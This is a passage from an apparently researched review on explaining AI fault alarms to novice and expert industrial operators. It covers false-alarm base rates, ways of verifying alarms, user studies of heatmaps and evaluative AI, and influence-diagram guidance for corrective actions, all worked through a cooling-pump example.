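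The effect is well established for learning, but the experiments differ from alarm response in two ways. They measured how well people learned, usually with later tests, whereas an operator has to act correctly now. The more knowledgeable participants were also typically students or trainees further along in their training, not people with decades in a job. The effect is a good reason to suspect that long explanations slow experts down, but it does not establish the length at which this starts.

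Studies of explainable AI suggest something similar. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) reports that domain experts want conversational AI systems to give brief answers they can act on, without definitions of familiar concepts, while domain novices want the concepts explained. It also reports that domain experts rely less on explanations of individual outputs, because they can often decide from the raw data, and care more about how the model works overall. The survey cites only one study for this second finding, so it is a possibility rather than a rule. For an alarm, it could mean that an expert would rather know how often the model has been right about this pump than see another chart of today's reading.

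### A radiologist's two designs

The most direct request for separate explanations comes from medicine. For *From Tool to Agent* (2026), Lee, Lee and Mutlu interviewed 16 American workers who regularly used AI at work. Six were doctors whose systems suggested diagnoses or marked possible abnormalities on scans. The doctors made the final decision, so their position resembles that of an operator with an AI alarm.

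The experienced doctors wanted short signals that would quickly support or challenge a judgement they had already made. Less experienced doctors needed fuller reasoning to help them learn how to approach a case. One radiologist complained that current systems do not distinguish between experienced and less experienced users: "Right now, it's all the same." In a design exercise during the same session, which the researchers had reported separately in 2024, this radiologist drew up separate explanations for experts and trainees. An acute-care physician recalled that the tools were too opaque to learn from during her training, and that she learned to use them only after developing her own judgement by other means.

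The radiologist also wanted to be warned when the AI might be unreliable, such as when it flags a suspected bleed but the scan's slices were too thick or the patient's data differed from the AI's training data. Several participants wanted to know which alternatives the system had rejected and why. A confidence score alone would not give the pump's operator equivalent information. The system would also need to state that its training data does not include the plant running at such low load, and explain why it rates a blocked strainer as more likely than a faulty transmitter.

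These interviews support the idea that experts and novices want different amounts of detail. But the trainees' version was what a practising radiologist thought trainees need, and nobody tested whether it improved their decisions. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) found 25 papers whose users differed in knowledge and experience. In some, experience affected how useful people found an explanation or what they thought of its size and structure, but the effect of experience on performance varied between studies.

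### When experience and expertise come apart

So far "expert" has meant someone with both practical experience and domain expertise, but many people have only one of them. People with a lot of experience but little domain expertise may accept a wrong explanation too easily, while those who have the expertise but little experience may understand an explanation and still not know what to do with it.

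A cracked bearing, for example, vibrates at a frequency that can be calculated. A technician who has replaced hundreds of bearings but never learned the calculation cannot tell whether an explanation highlights the right frequency. Long experience may even make the technician more confident in a wrong explanation if it names a fault common on that machine. A recent engineering graduate could check the frequency but might not know whether the machine can run until the weekend or has to stop now.

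The two would therefore need different things from a pump alarm. The experienced operator without much theory needs evidence that does not depend on theory, such as being told what the pressure drop should be if the strainer is blocked. The graduate can work that out but needs practical guidance, such as how to start the standby pump without disturbing the reactor and whom to call. Giving both the same novice tutorial would waste their time.

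People with both practical experience and domain expertise might rely on explanations the least, in line with what Ziadeh and Knoche report about domain experts. This would be good if they ignored explanations that were wrong or added nothing new, but it would be underreliance if they rejected correct AI advice. Interviews could reveal how each group interprets an explanation and which parts they find confusing. Testing whether the explanation improves or worsens decisions would require an experiment that measures practical experience and domain expertise separately.

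### What operators in a copper mine and a paper mill asked for

The EXPLAIN project, which produced the Boxberg dashboard, also worked with operators at a Swedish copper mine and a Swedish paper company. In *Human-Centered Explainable-Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Zhang, Brorsson and colleagues (2024) tested a prototype with 14 control-room operators. Eight worked in copper flotation, which separates copper minerals from ground ore by making them stick to air bubbles. The other six ran a digester, the vessel that cooks wood chips into paper pulp. The AI forecast a key measure of each process. For the pulp, this was the Kappa number, which indicates how much lignin remains. The prototype gave forecasts rather than alarms, but operators similarly had to decide whether to believe the model and how to interpret its explanations.

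The dashboard showed the forecast, its past accuracy, a matrix of each sensor's importance to the model, and the sensors' trends. Most operators did not understand the matrix at first glance. Once they did, it helped them decide which sensors to look at first, but they still had trouble seeing why a sensor had received a particular score.

The operators wanted to compare sensors. In their normal work, they plot several variables on one chart and look for patterns that would explain a change. The prototype could not show every sensor at once, so they had to find one, remember its value and scroll to the next. One operator said that being able to compare variables, as in the existing system, would increase trust in the new one. Operators also wanted an easy way to give feedback and to learn how it affected the model.

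Most participants mistakenly thought the model itself adjusted the important variables to improve the results, and a few believed it could change the process directly, for example by altering the dose of chemicals in the flotation tanks. This was a reasonable guess because their plants already had many automatic controls. But the misunderstanding could be dangerous during an alarm, because an operator who thinks the AI is already correcting the problem may wait instead of acting. An explanation should therefore make clear that the AI only raises the alarm and that the response is up to the operator.

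Some operators also misread the accuracy display, mistaking the ranges in which the measure had fallen for the limits within which the process should stay. Even after the researchers corrected this misunderstanding, operators generally did not use past accuracy to judge the forecast. Participants also could not see why the flotation model used inputs with no counterpart in the plant, such as a coded day of the month.

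Zhang and colleagues suggest that an explanation can build trust by showing the variables operators consider important, even if the model relied on others. This would be risky for alarms. If the model raised an alarm because of the day of the month, the operator should be able to find that out, but an explanation showing sensible pressures and flows would hide the flaw. It would be better to show the familiar readings as evidence about the process, separately from the account of what the model used.

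A later flotation dashboard from the same project offered a sensor plot, a forecast uncertainty band, a choice of models and similar past situations. According to the EXPLAIN Project, the operators found the sensor overview more useful than the list of models, and they differed in how well they understood the uncertainty band. Past strategies that had worked were helpful, but drawing old trends over current ones could confuse people. At Boxberg, operators especially valued past cases with links to logbook entries that suggested a solution. They also preferred to open the dashboard when they needed it rather than keep it always on screen.

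That interest in solutions suggests that experienced operators want guidance too, since the Boxberg group ranged from trainees to operators with 40 years at the plant. Mević and Krivić's *Explainability Requirements for Industry 5.0* (2026) reports a similar wish among four process engineers at the chip manufacturer Infineon, who had been with the company for between 1.5 and 25 years. In interviews, they said they wanted to know why something had gone wrong and where to look for the error, as well as the basics of how the algorithm works.

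Mević and Krivić attribute differences in what the engineers needed mainly to their jobs: two kept production running reliably and two developed new processes. With two people in each job, nobody can separate the effect of the job from that of the individual. But a control-room operator and a field operator with equal experience might also need different explanations of an alarm, because the first has to decide whether to start the standby pump and the second has to find the strainer.

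None of these industrial studies compared novices with experts. According to The EXPLAIN Project, clear explanations should help experts verify alarms and give less experienced operators the guidance they need. This division is a sensible design goal, but the operators' own requests overlap more than it implies.

### Knowledge of AI

In the mine and the mill, participants who knew less about AI often mistook an important sensor for a *cause* of the forecast change, which had little to do with how well they knew the process. This led to confusion when the model's forecast of the Kappa number relied heavily on the Kappa number itself. A data scientist would find that unremarkable, because recent values of a measurement often predict its next value, but it makes no sense to an operator who takes it to mean that the Kappa number causes itself.

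Knowing more about AI has its own risks for operators. *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) compared people with and without an AI background. Participants watched three simulated robots cross a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to fetch food for stranded explorers. The robots made the same moves and differed only in how they explained them. One gave reasons in words, another stated its actions without reasons, and the third displayed the numerical estimates of how good each possible action was, which determined its choices.

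People with and without an AI background both trusted the robot's numbers more than was warranted, and those with the background were more prone to do so. The numbers accurately recorded the robot's calculation but did not explain why one action was better than another. The experiment shows that knowledge of AI can make numbers more persuasive. It did not test whether AI-trained operators would follow more false alarms, because it measured impressions, such as confidence in the robot, and participants did not have to accept or reject advice.

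In other respects, a background in AI helps people ask better questions. Ehsan and colleagues cite fieldwork in which business analysts treated a model's accuracy score as a general grade, while data scientists wanted to know what kinds of errors the model made. Similarly, an operator with a background in AI who hears that a model is "95% accurate" might ask how many of its errors are false alarms and how many are missed faults.

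Novice and expert data scientists also use explanations differently. Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, gave 12 experts and 11 novices in machine learning passenger data from the *Titanic* and SHAP attributions for a model's predictions. The novices tended to let the attributions guide their whole analysis, which encouraged exploration but risked overreliance. The experts started from their own hypotheses and consulted SHAP selectively. They were more critical but less flexible. On ten questions about the data and the model, the novices scored 81% and the experts 74%, but with only 23 participants this gap could easily be due to chance. Both groups rated their confidence at about 6 out of 7, despite the experts' caution.

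It is safest to give operators explanations that require little knowledge of AI. "Anomaly score 14" means something only to someone who knows how the model computes it. "Flow is 8 cubic metres an hour lower than the motor current implies" gives the operator two readings to check. This is still a number, and people may trust it too much, but they can compare it with the plant.

### Needs by user

The table below summarizes these needs. It is best read one row at a time, because a person may be a novice in one respect and an expert in another. For example, a long-serving operator who knows little theory might want the plant's own codes and also need help interpreting the evidence.

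No row is marked "tested" because none of the studies at Boxberg, the copper mine and the paper mill included an experiment in which novice and expert operators handled alarms with and without the feature.

| Need | Novice | Expert | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Plain equipment names, with unfamiliar terms explained | The plant's usual names and codes, without definitions | Reported by users, including the Boxberg operators who asked for decoded sensor names |
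| Amount of detail | The reasoning in full, one step at a time | A short signal, with more on request | Reported by users in medicine; inferred from theory for operators |
| Evidence | A few readings to check, and what each should show if the alarm is true | Trends of related sensors on one chart, chosen by the operator | Sensor comparison reported by operators of unspecified experience; the split inferred from theory |
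| Uncertainty | A plain warning when the alarm needs a second check, and how to make it | The conditions in which the model is unreliable, and the alternatives it rejected | Expert's need reported by users in medicine; novice's need inferred from theory |
| Recommended action | The next step, the reason for it and what to check first | Similar past cases and what solved them | Past solutions reported as helpful by operators of mixed experience; the split inferred from theory |
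| Timing | Guidance as soon as the alarm sounds, with background teaching left for later | Evidence at once, and other material only on demand | On-demand display reported by operators of mixed experience; the split inferred from theory |

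## How does an expert verify an alarm, and do explanations help?

Even an accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms, because faults are rare. Suppose an AI model examines 10,000 time windows, of which 20 contain a fault. The model catches 95% of the faults and wrongly flags 1% of the normal windows. It raises 19 true alarms and about 100 false ones, so only 16% of its alarms are true.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer in one line:

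P(fault | alarm) = (0.95 × 0.002) / (0.95 × 0.002 + 0.01 × 0.998) = 0.16,

where 0.002 is the share of windows that contain a fault. An operator who hears that the model catches 95% of faults may expect 95% of its alarms to be true. But 95% is the chance of an alarm when there is a fault, and the operator needs to know the chance of a fault when there is an alarm. If each window lasts a minute, the 10,000 windows cover about a week. The operator gets about 17 alarms a day, and fewer than three of them are real.

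Now suppose the operator has an independent check that confirms 90% of true alarms and 10% of false ones. Most of the alarms that pass the check are real:

| | True alarms | False alarms | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 19 | 100 | 16% |
| Confirmed by one check | 17 | 10 | 63% |
| Confirmed by two independent checks | 15 | 1 | 94% |

Each check also rejects some real faults, so an operator who acts only on alarms that pass both will miss about four of the 19. If the fault could overheat a reactor and the standby pump is easy to start, it may be better to start the pump after one confirmation, or even before any.

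Verifying alarms takes time. The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes studies in which frequent false alarms or poorly integrated displays gave clinicians more to review and disrupted their work. An explanation would therefore be useful if it made each check faster or more accurate.

### What makes a check independent

The rise from 16% to 63% depends on the check and the detector making errors for different reasons. If whatever caused a false alarm also misleads the check, the check will confirm more than 10% of the false alarms.

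An attribution fails this test because the software computes it from the same readings that raised the alarm. For the pump, flow tends to rank first whether the strainer is blocked or the transmitter is faulty. If flow ranks first in 90% of true alarms and 90% of false ones, its ranking leaves the chance of a real fault unchanged at 16%.

The attribution can still show the operator which reading not to use for confirmation. If the flow reading produced most of the score, the operator needs evidence from another instrument. Motor current is a good choice for a constant-speed pump because it depends on how much water the pump is moving, not on the flow transmitter's reading.

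Suppose the motor draws 40 amperes at a flow of 100 cubic metres an hour and about 35 at 78. When the low-flow alarm sounds, everyone in the control room can see the ammeter, but an expert also knows that it should read about 35 if the flow has really dropped and 40 if only the transmitter has failed. A reading of 37 or 38 is inconclusive, so the expert might then check the pressure drop across the strainer.

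The test can still mislead. A change in supply voltage can alter the current while the flow stays the same. Two instruments connected to the same faulty input card may give wrong readings at the same time, and the operator may mistake this for confirmation. A normal reactor temperature in the first minute doesn't rule out a loss of cooling, because the reactor takes several minutes to warm.

The AI model may also have used the motor current to raise the alarm. If so, the current is not completely independent evidence, and the 63% would be too optimistic. If the attribution gives the current a large share of the score, the ammeter itself could be faulty, so the operator should check something that doesn't depend on it.

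### Does the explanation make the answer easier to check?

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they help people verify the AI's answer. In one of their examples, an AI says there is a way through a maze, and a person must either trust it or solve the maze. If the AI also draws the route, the person can quickly check whether it crosses a wall. The drawn route works better for confirming the answer than for rejecting it, because a route that crosses a wall doesn't prove that no other route exists.

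Few explanations are this easy to check. Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier studies, on tasks such as predicting income or detecting fake reviews. In all five cases where they judged that the explanation allowed verification, a person and an AI together did better than either alone. In the other 24, the pair either did no better or did just as well with only the AI's advice and confidence score. This pattern supports their argument but is not an independent test of it, because they decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were published.

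They give two reasons why attributions rarely help. The AI may be wrong for a plausible reason, as when it points to a low flow reading that comes from a faulty transmitter. It may also be right for a strange reason, and the operator might then reject a true alarm or have to investigate from scratch.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, describe people as weighing effort against benefit when they decide whether to accept an AI's answer, check it, or ignore it and do the task alone. If an explanation makes checking no easier, people have no more reason to check. They should check more, and rely less on wrong answers, when the task is hard and the explanation greatly reduces the effort of checking.

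To verify the pump alarm, the operator has to decide which readings to look at, find them on the screen and remember their normal values. An attribution might help with the first step, but an expert often already knows where to look. A display that puts the motor current next to its normal value would help with the other two. Fok and Weld argue that, for a single decision, being able to verify the answer matters more than whether the explanation faithfully describes the model. The motor current would help the operator verify the alarm even if the model had never used it.

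Alarms are still harder to verify than mazes, because an ammeter reading only makes one answer more likely, whereas a valid route proves that a maze has been solved. Some faults can't be checked with an independent instrument, so someone has to go and look at the equipment.

### Evidence for and against each cause

Fok and Weld also consider a harder maze with three exits, where the task is to find the nearest. A route to one exit is no longer enough, because the person must compare it with routes to the other two. An operator choosing between possible causes of an alarm has the same problem, because evidence that fits a blocked strainer is of little use if it fits a faulty transmitter equally well.

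*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes building decision support around this kind of comparison. The system would narrow down the possibilities and let the person ask for evidence for and against each one, rather than recommending one answer and justifying it. Miller calls this evaluative AI. In one example, a system for diagnosing skin lesions reduces seven possible conditions to three, and the doctor can then see which features support or contradict each one.

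Suppose the pump's flow reading, motor current and pressure drop across the strainer are all low. A display of this kind might show:

| Reading | Blocked strainer | Half-closed outlet valve | Faulty flow transmitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low flow reading | For | For | For |
| Low motor current | For | For | Against |
| Low pressure drop across strainer | Against | For | Against |

An operator who expected a blocked strainer would see that the pressure drop contradicts this. The pressure drop falls when less water passes through a clean strainer, so a lower drop points to the valve. The flow reading might dominate an attribution chart, but it fits all three causes, so it can't help the operator choose between them.

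Looking for contrary evidence seems to matter more than keeping an open mind. Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixed on one diagnosis did poorly, and those who kept every option open did not do much better. The trainees who made the best decisions quickly settled on a diagnosis and then looked for evidence against it. This approach suits experts, who often recognise a likely cause at once.

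#### Putting a number on the evidence

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested a version of the idea that gives each piece of evidence a weight:

weight = log ( P(reading | this cause) / P(reading | any other cause) ).

A positive weight supports the cause and a negative weight counts against it. If a check confirms 90% of true alarms and 10% of false ones, a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 9 and a weight, its natural logarithm, of about 2.2. Adding the weights gives the total evidence for a cause only if the readings are independent once the cause is known. Sensor readings in a plant often move together, so the sum may count the same evidence several times.

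In the main experiment, 302 people recruited online judged whether 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. The AI model was wrong about half of the houses. One group saw the model's prediction with the evidence for it, and another saw evidence for and against all three price categories but no prediction. The second group's answers matched 53% of the model's wrong predictions, compared with 74% for the first group. They also differed from 24% of its correct predictions, compared with 18% for the first group. The second group's probability estimates were slightly more accurate, and both groups took about the same time.

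Showing people evidence for every option did not prevent errors when the evidence was misleading. For one house, all the evidence favoured a medium price and everyone chose it, but the true price was high. A faulty transmitter could cause a similar error if several pieces of evidence depended on its reading.

A second test was less encouraging. Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, asked people recruited online to estimate how likely each of four strangers was to earn more than the median income. The evaluative AI group had to press buttons to see the evidence. They made little use of it, and their decisions did not improve significantly. Le and colleagues displayed some evidence by default, which may partly explain the different results, although the tasks and the format of the evidence also differed.

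Both studies tested members of the public on unfamiliar cases, not operators on their own plant. Miller also acknowledges that comparing options is likely to take more mental effort, and recommends evaluative AI for infrequent, important decisions when people have time to explore. This approach could suit a single puzzling alarm on a quiet shift, but it is unlikely to suit an alarm flood.

### A factory where heatmaps helped

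The best evidence that explanations can help experienced industrial workers catch AI errors comes from a Siemens electronics factory in Switzerland. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) analysed the decisions of 48 factory workers in a 2021 experiment. The researchers defined the workers as experts because they had quality-control experience and knew the products. The workers had worked for 13.8 years on average.

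Each worker inspected 200 photographs of circuit boards, 28 of them defective, and had about ten seconds for each. An AI system gave every board a score from 0 to 100, and a score below 90 suggested a defect. The researchers randomly assigned the workers to see either the score alone or the score with a heatmap of suspicious areas. Both groups could compare each board with a picture of a faultless one.

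| Measure | Score only | Score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Defective boards found | 82.0% | 93.0% |
| Balanced accuracy (average for good and defective boards) | 88.6% | 96.3% |
| Correct AI predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% |
| Wrong AI predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% |
| Typical time per board | 5.0 seconds | 4.9 seconds |

The median error rate was five times lower with the heatmaps. Workers with heatmaps followed the AI more often when it was right and overruled it more often when it was wrong, so they had not simply become more trusting. Nearly three-quarters of these workers had a higher balanced accuracy than the AI alone.

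The result for wrong predictions rests on very few boards. The AI's published accuracy implies that it made only five errors in 200 images, missing two defects and flagging three good boards. By the same figures, 26 of its 29 warnings were true, or 90%, compared with 16% in the alarm example. The experiment therefore can't show whether heatmaps would still help workers who faced mostly false alarms. In the preprint, Senoner and colleagues note that defects were more common than in the workers' normal job, but they think this had little effect on the comparison because both groups saw the same images.

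#### Why a defect on a board is easier to verify

If the heatmap highlights a missing component, the worker can look at that part of the photograph and see the gap. The photograph is evidence the worker can judge without relying on the AI's score. The heatmap makes this evidence easier to find, much as a drawn route makes a maze easier to check.

An operator can't look inside the pump in the same way. The fault is hidden in a pipe, the evidence comes from instruments that may be faulty, and some signs take minutes to appear. There may also be no fixed reference like the picture of a faultless board, because normal flow and current change with the plant's load. Highlighting the flow reading draws the operator's attention to it, but the reading alone doesn't show whether the water has slowed.

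A second experiment by Senoner and colleagues suggests that the benefit depends on how clearly people can see the evidence. In 2024 they asked 113 radiologists to look for lung lesions, which are often small and easy to miss, on chest X-rays. Heatmaps raised balanced accuracy from 79.1% to 83.8%, mainly because the radiologists reported fewer lesions that weren't there. But the heatmaps didn't make the radiologists better at catching the AI's mistakes. They overruled 50.8% of its wrong predictions with heatmaps, compared with 57.7% without them.

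Heatmaps have a mixed record elsewhere too. *How explainable AI affects human performance*, a 2024 review of 68 user studies, found that they can improve performance but that many studies show no effect or harm. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations of general AI advice did not help people tell good advice from bad. The Siemens result is therefore encouraging for visual inspection but weak evidence for alarms about hidden process faults.

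### A maintenance study where reasons did not help

A study of industrial equipment monitored by sensors found no clear benefit. In *An Empirical Study on Automation Transparency*, Rajabiyazdi, Jamieson and Quispe (2021) gave 24 chemical engineering students a simulated aid for maintaining a hydraulic system. The aid estimated whether a valve, pump or cooler was working normally, had a minor malfunction or had failed. The students knew some process engineering, but only ten had worked in process operations, so they were not experts in the sense used here.

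Each student made 48 judgements, and the aid was wrong in eight of them. In the advice-only condition, students saw the aid's estimate, the sensor data and a table of probabilities. In the other conditions, they also saw how much weight the aid had given each sensor, the if-then rules behind its estimate, or both. None of these additions significantly improved students' estimates or their ability to reject the aid's errors, and none significantly changed trust, workload or response time.

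Part of the reason may be that the students had already learned to check the answer by looking up five sensor values, comparing them with thresholds and averaging the resulting probabilities. The weights and rules described how the aid had reached its estimate, but the students still had to do this work. At Siemens, by contrast, the heatmap showed workers which part of the board to inspect.

This fits Fok and Weld's argument, but not perfectly. In half of its errors, the aid had used a sensor that the company's rules did not allow, and the list of weights should have made this easy to spot. So making errors quick to find may not be enough if people don't look for them.

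The study was also too small to rule out a useful benefit. Each student saw only two errors in each condition, which gave the group 48 chances to reject an error. The estimated odds of rejecting an error were 43% higher with the weights than without, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. The researchers also simplified the original model and calculated the weights from engineering principles, so the study doesn't show how well people would use attributions from a working model.

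### Alarms with a middle level

An ordinary alarm is either on or off, so a barely abnormal score and an extreme one produce the same signal. A three-state alarm adds a level between normal and alarm, such as "possible fault", so the operator can treat weak and strong evidence differently.

The 119 alarms from the opening example show how this could help. Suppose 25 of them have very high scores, and 15 of those are real. The other 94 have moderate scores, and only four of those are real. Labelling the first group "likely" and the second "possible" would let the operator distinguish a 60% chance of a fault from a 4% chance. The labels keep information that an on-off alarm would discard, though they add no independent evidence. But operators may learn to ignore the "possible" alarms and miss the four real faults among them.

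Some experimental evidence supports the idea. *A study on trust in alarms in a nuclear power plant* (2015) tested undergraduates in a simplified process-control simulation with simple and complex faults. Participants performed better with three-state alarms than with two-state ones, and trusted them more. *Fault Diagnosis with Multi-State Alarms in a Nuclear Power Control Simulation*, an earlier conference paper, reports the same findings. It measured how well participants distinguished true alarms from false ones and how readily they responded to alarms. The distinction matters because an operator who responds to every alarm will catch every fault the detector flags without being any better at verifying alarms.

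The two papers describe such similar experiments that they should not count as two independent results. Their findings may not carry over to experts, who can often judge the strength of the evidence from the readings. Greater trust is useful only if the labels are accurate. If "likely" alarms are real only 20% of the time, a graded alarm could mislead operators more than a plain one.

### Displays that operators helped to design

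The displays that operators helped to develop at Boxberg and in the Swedish flotation plant already include some of what an expert needs to verify an alarm. The Boxberg display plots actual and expected trends, which makes a reading quicker to check, the kind of saving that Vasconcelos and colleagues describe. But the same autoencoder that raised the alarm also generates the expected trend, so the comparison is not an independent check.

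Plotting several sensors on one chart, as the flotation operators wanted, would be more useful here. An expert could plot the pump's flow and motor current together and see whether they had fallen at the same time. Letting the expert choose the sensors also matters, because the designers may not have anticipated the test that a particular fault requires.

The Boxberg display also groups ordinary alarms with the AI alarm they accompany. An alarm for a high pressure drop across the strainer would support the AI's warning because it comes from another instrument. A low-flow alarm would look like confirmation but add no support if it came from the same transmitter as the AI's warning. The display could mark alarms that depend on the same instrument.

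Neither project tested whether these features helped operators tell true alarms from false ones. A plant could collect some of the necessary evidence by recording whether each alarm was real. The operator might then see that seven of the last 40 AI alarms on this pump were real, which is a better starting point for verification than a general claim about the model's accuracy. The record should draw on what technicians found when they inspected the equipment, because an operator who habitually rejects alarms could skew a record based only on the "confirm" and "reject" buttons.

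## How can an explanation guide a novice to the right corrective action?

Besides showing which readings contributed to an alarm, an explanation for a novice needs to give the cause, the available actions, their consequences and a way to confirm that the action worked. Suppose the attribution assigns 64% of the anomaly score to the cooling-water flow reading, and the novice confirms that the flow is low. The right response is to start the standby pump. An expert knows this from memory, but a novice can't work it out from the percentage.

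The novice first needs to know the cause, because several faults can produce the same attribution. Starting the standby pump solves the problem if the strainer is blocked, but not if somebody has half-closed a valve on the pipe that both pumps feed. Next, the novice needs to know which actions are possible. An attribution doesn't show this, because it ranks sensors rather than the pumps and valves the operator works with. The novice also needs to know what each action would do, including what would happen if the diagnosis is wrong.

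The novice then has to check whether the action worked, because the result is also new evidence about the cause. After the switch, the flow should return to about 100 cubic metres an hour, and the reactor temperature should level out within minutes. If the flow reading stays at 78 while the standby pump's motor draws its normal 40 amperes, the transmitter is probably faulty after all. If the current is low too, the restriction is probably in the shared pipe.

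### Why a counterfactual is not an instruction

A novice could act on the earlier counterfactual, that no alarm would have sounded if the flow had read 96 instead of 90, without fixing the problem. It seems closer to advice because it can be read as a suggestion to raise the flow, but a novice could also raise the reading by recalibrating the transmitter. That would silence the alarm and leave the reactor just as short of water.

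Laying out the causes in order makes the difference easier to see. A blocked strainer reduces the flow, which lowers the reading and warms the reactor, while a transmitter fault lowers only the reading. A change affects only what comes after it in this chain, so changing the reading can't unblock the strainer or cool the reactor.

Researchers who study causation write do(X) for deliberately setting X, as opposed to merely observing it. For the pump with a blocked strainer:

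P(overheating | do(reading = 96)) = P(overheating)

P(overheating | do(standby pump on)) < P(overheating)

The first line holds because no automatic controller acts on the flow reading. *Observing* a reading of 96 is different because, if the transmitter works, a higher reading means that more water is flowing and the reactor is less likely to overheat. An autoencoder trained on normal operation has learned only from observation. Its training data don't show what happens when someone starts the standby pump during a blockage, so it cannot supply the second line.

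Some counterfactuals identify a real cause but no action the operator can take, such as "no alarm would have sounded if the river had carried less debris". A counterfactual may be most useful as a target. For example, once the standby pump is running, the novice can check that the flow has risen above 96.

### Weighing the actions

An influence diagram is a network that connects causes, actions and costs. It extends a Bayesian network, which records how likely each event is given the events that influence it. The influence diagram adds nodes for the decisions a person can make and nodes for the value or cost of each outcome. Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, give the standard rule for choosing an action *a*:

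EU(*a*) = Σ U(*a*, *h*) × P(*h* | evidence),

where *h* runs over the possible causes, U is the value of taking the action when that cause is the true one, and P is the cause's probability given the readings. The best action has the highest expected utility or, if the numbers are costs, the lowest expected cost.

Suppose that, based on the readings, there is a 70% chance the strainer is blocked and a 30% chance the transmitter is faulty. The losses below are invented and have no particular unit.

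| Action | Cost if the strainer is blocked | Cost if the transmitter is faulty | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start the standby pump | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Inspect the strainer first | 20 | 1 | 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 1 = 14.3 |
| Ignore the alarm | 100 | 0 | 0.7 × 100 = 70 |

Starting the pump is best even though there is a 30% chance that nothing is wrong with the water. To find out how unlikely the blockage must be before inspecting becomes the better choice, let *p* be its probability and set the two costs equal:

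20*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*) = 5, so *p* = 4/19, or about 21%.

The operator should inspect first if the probability of a blocked strainer is between about 1.2% and 21%, and ignore the alarm only if it is lower. The novice therefore doesn't need to be sure of the diagnosis, only to know whether its probability is above or below 21%. In the earlier example of a detector with many false alarms, 16% of alarms were true before any check, and 63% of those confirmed by one check were true. If every true alarm meant a blocked strainer, these costs would favour inspecting first at 16% and starting the pump at 63%.

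The costs can change the decision as much as the probabilities can. If the reactor could safely run for an hour on reduced cooling, the delay for an inspection might cost 6 instead of 20. The expected cost of inspecting would fall to 4.5, and inspecting first would be better even at 70%. Two plants with the same alarm may therefore need different instructions. Engineers who know the equipment should set the costs.

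The same arithmetic shows when another check is worth waiting for. If the probability of a blockage starts at 70%, a check that confirms 90% of blockages and wrongly confirms 10% of transmitter faults would raise it to 95% if positive. A negative result would lower it to just under 21%, where starting the pump and inspecting first have almost the same expected loss. On average, the check would reduce the expected loss by only 0.03 units. A novice who can see the motor current at a glance should look at it, but should not delay starting the standby pump to look for more evidence. The check would be worth much more if the proposed action were an emergency shutdown, which causes a large loss when the alarm is false.

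### An influence diagram for a chemical plant

Mietkiewicz and colleagues built influence diagrams for the simulated formaldehyde plant described earlier. Two of their three fault scenarios concern a methanol storage tank. As a pump draws methanol out, nitrogen flows in to maintain the pressure. If the nitrogen stops, the pressure falls. The tank may then implode, or air may enter and form a flammable mixture.

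The researchers based the tank's diagram mainly on physical equations, such as the gas law that relates the pressure to the amount of nitrogen and the space it fills. To detect a fault, the software looks for readings that don't belong together, using the measure

conflict = log ( P(reading 1) × P(reading 2) × … / P(all the readings together) ).

A positive conflict value means the readings occur together less often than they would if they were unrelated. In an invented example, the nitrogen controller is on automatic 90% of the time, the flow is low 5% of the time, and both are true 0.5% of the time. The conflict is log(0.9 × 0.05 / 0.005), or about 2.2. The software then tries adding possible faults. Suppose the valve is in a failed state 0.5% of the time, and all three conditions occur together 0.4% of the time. Adding the failure changes the conflict to about −2.9, so a failed valve would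 explain the readings.

Next, the software predicts the next ten minutes in one-minute intervals and compares the expected utility of different actions. A tank explosion, for example, has an estimated cost of about a million dollars. The operator sees the detected fault, its possible consequences and the recommended steps.

In the first scenario, a pressure controller failed, and the recommendation was to switch the nitrogen to manual control and set the flow between 4 and 7 cubic metres an hour. Because the diagram gives ranges, a second model, trained by trial and error (reinforcement learning), suggested an exact value of 5.6. The software shows the exact value only if it lies inside the diagram's range, and otherwise shows the range alone. This safeguard is sensible because the reasons for the exact value are much harder to inspect than the diagram.

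The second scenario shows why an action's result should feed back into the diagnosis. The nitrogen supply itself had failed, but the diagram first showed the control valve as the cause. When the flow was still low ten seconds later, the diagnosis changed to a failure of the main supply. The new recommendation was to switch to the backup, which takes two minutes to start, and meanwhile to reduce the pump's power so that the pressure would fall more slowly.

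The method is hard to extend to a whole plant. Mietkiewicz and colleagues considered a model of the entire process infeasible for their study and built a smaller one for the third scenario, a cooling fault that threatens the reactor. The experiments therefore tested the AI on faults its designers had prepared for. A novice would also need to know when a fault lies outside the diagram, because the calculation can only choose among the causes and actions included in the diagram.

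### Putting the reasons to a novice

Expected costs of 5, 14.3 and 70 would mean little to most operators, but the reasoning behind them is easy to put into words. For the pump, interpretable guidance might read:

| Part of the guidance | Message |
|---|---|
| Likely cause | The strainer is probably blocked. The flow transmitter may be faulty instead. |
| Quick check | If the strainer is blocked, its pressure drop is high and the motor current is below 40 amperes. |
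| Action | Start the standby pump. Then send someone to clean the strainer. |
| Reason | Switching pumps does little harm if the alarm is false. Waiting could overheat the reactor. |
| Sign of success | The flow returns to about 100. Allow a few minutes for the reactor temperature to settle. |
| If that fails | If the flow reading stays low but the new pump's current is normal, call an instrument technician. |

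The reason given for a recommended action should compare it with the alternatives and state that the diagnosis could be wrong. "Flow is the most important sensor" would explain the alarm, but not why the operator should start a pump instead of inspecting the strainer. The reason should also come from the calculation that selected the action, because a plausible sentence written separately could hide a badly chosen cost or probability.

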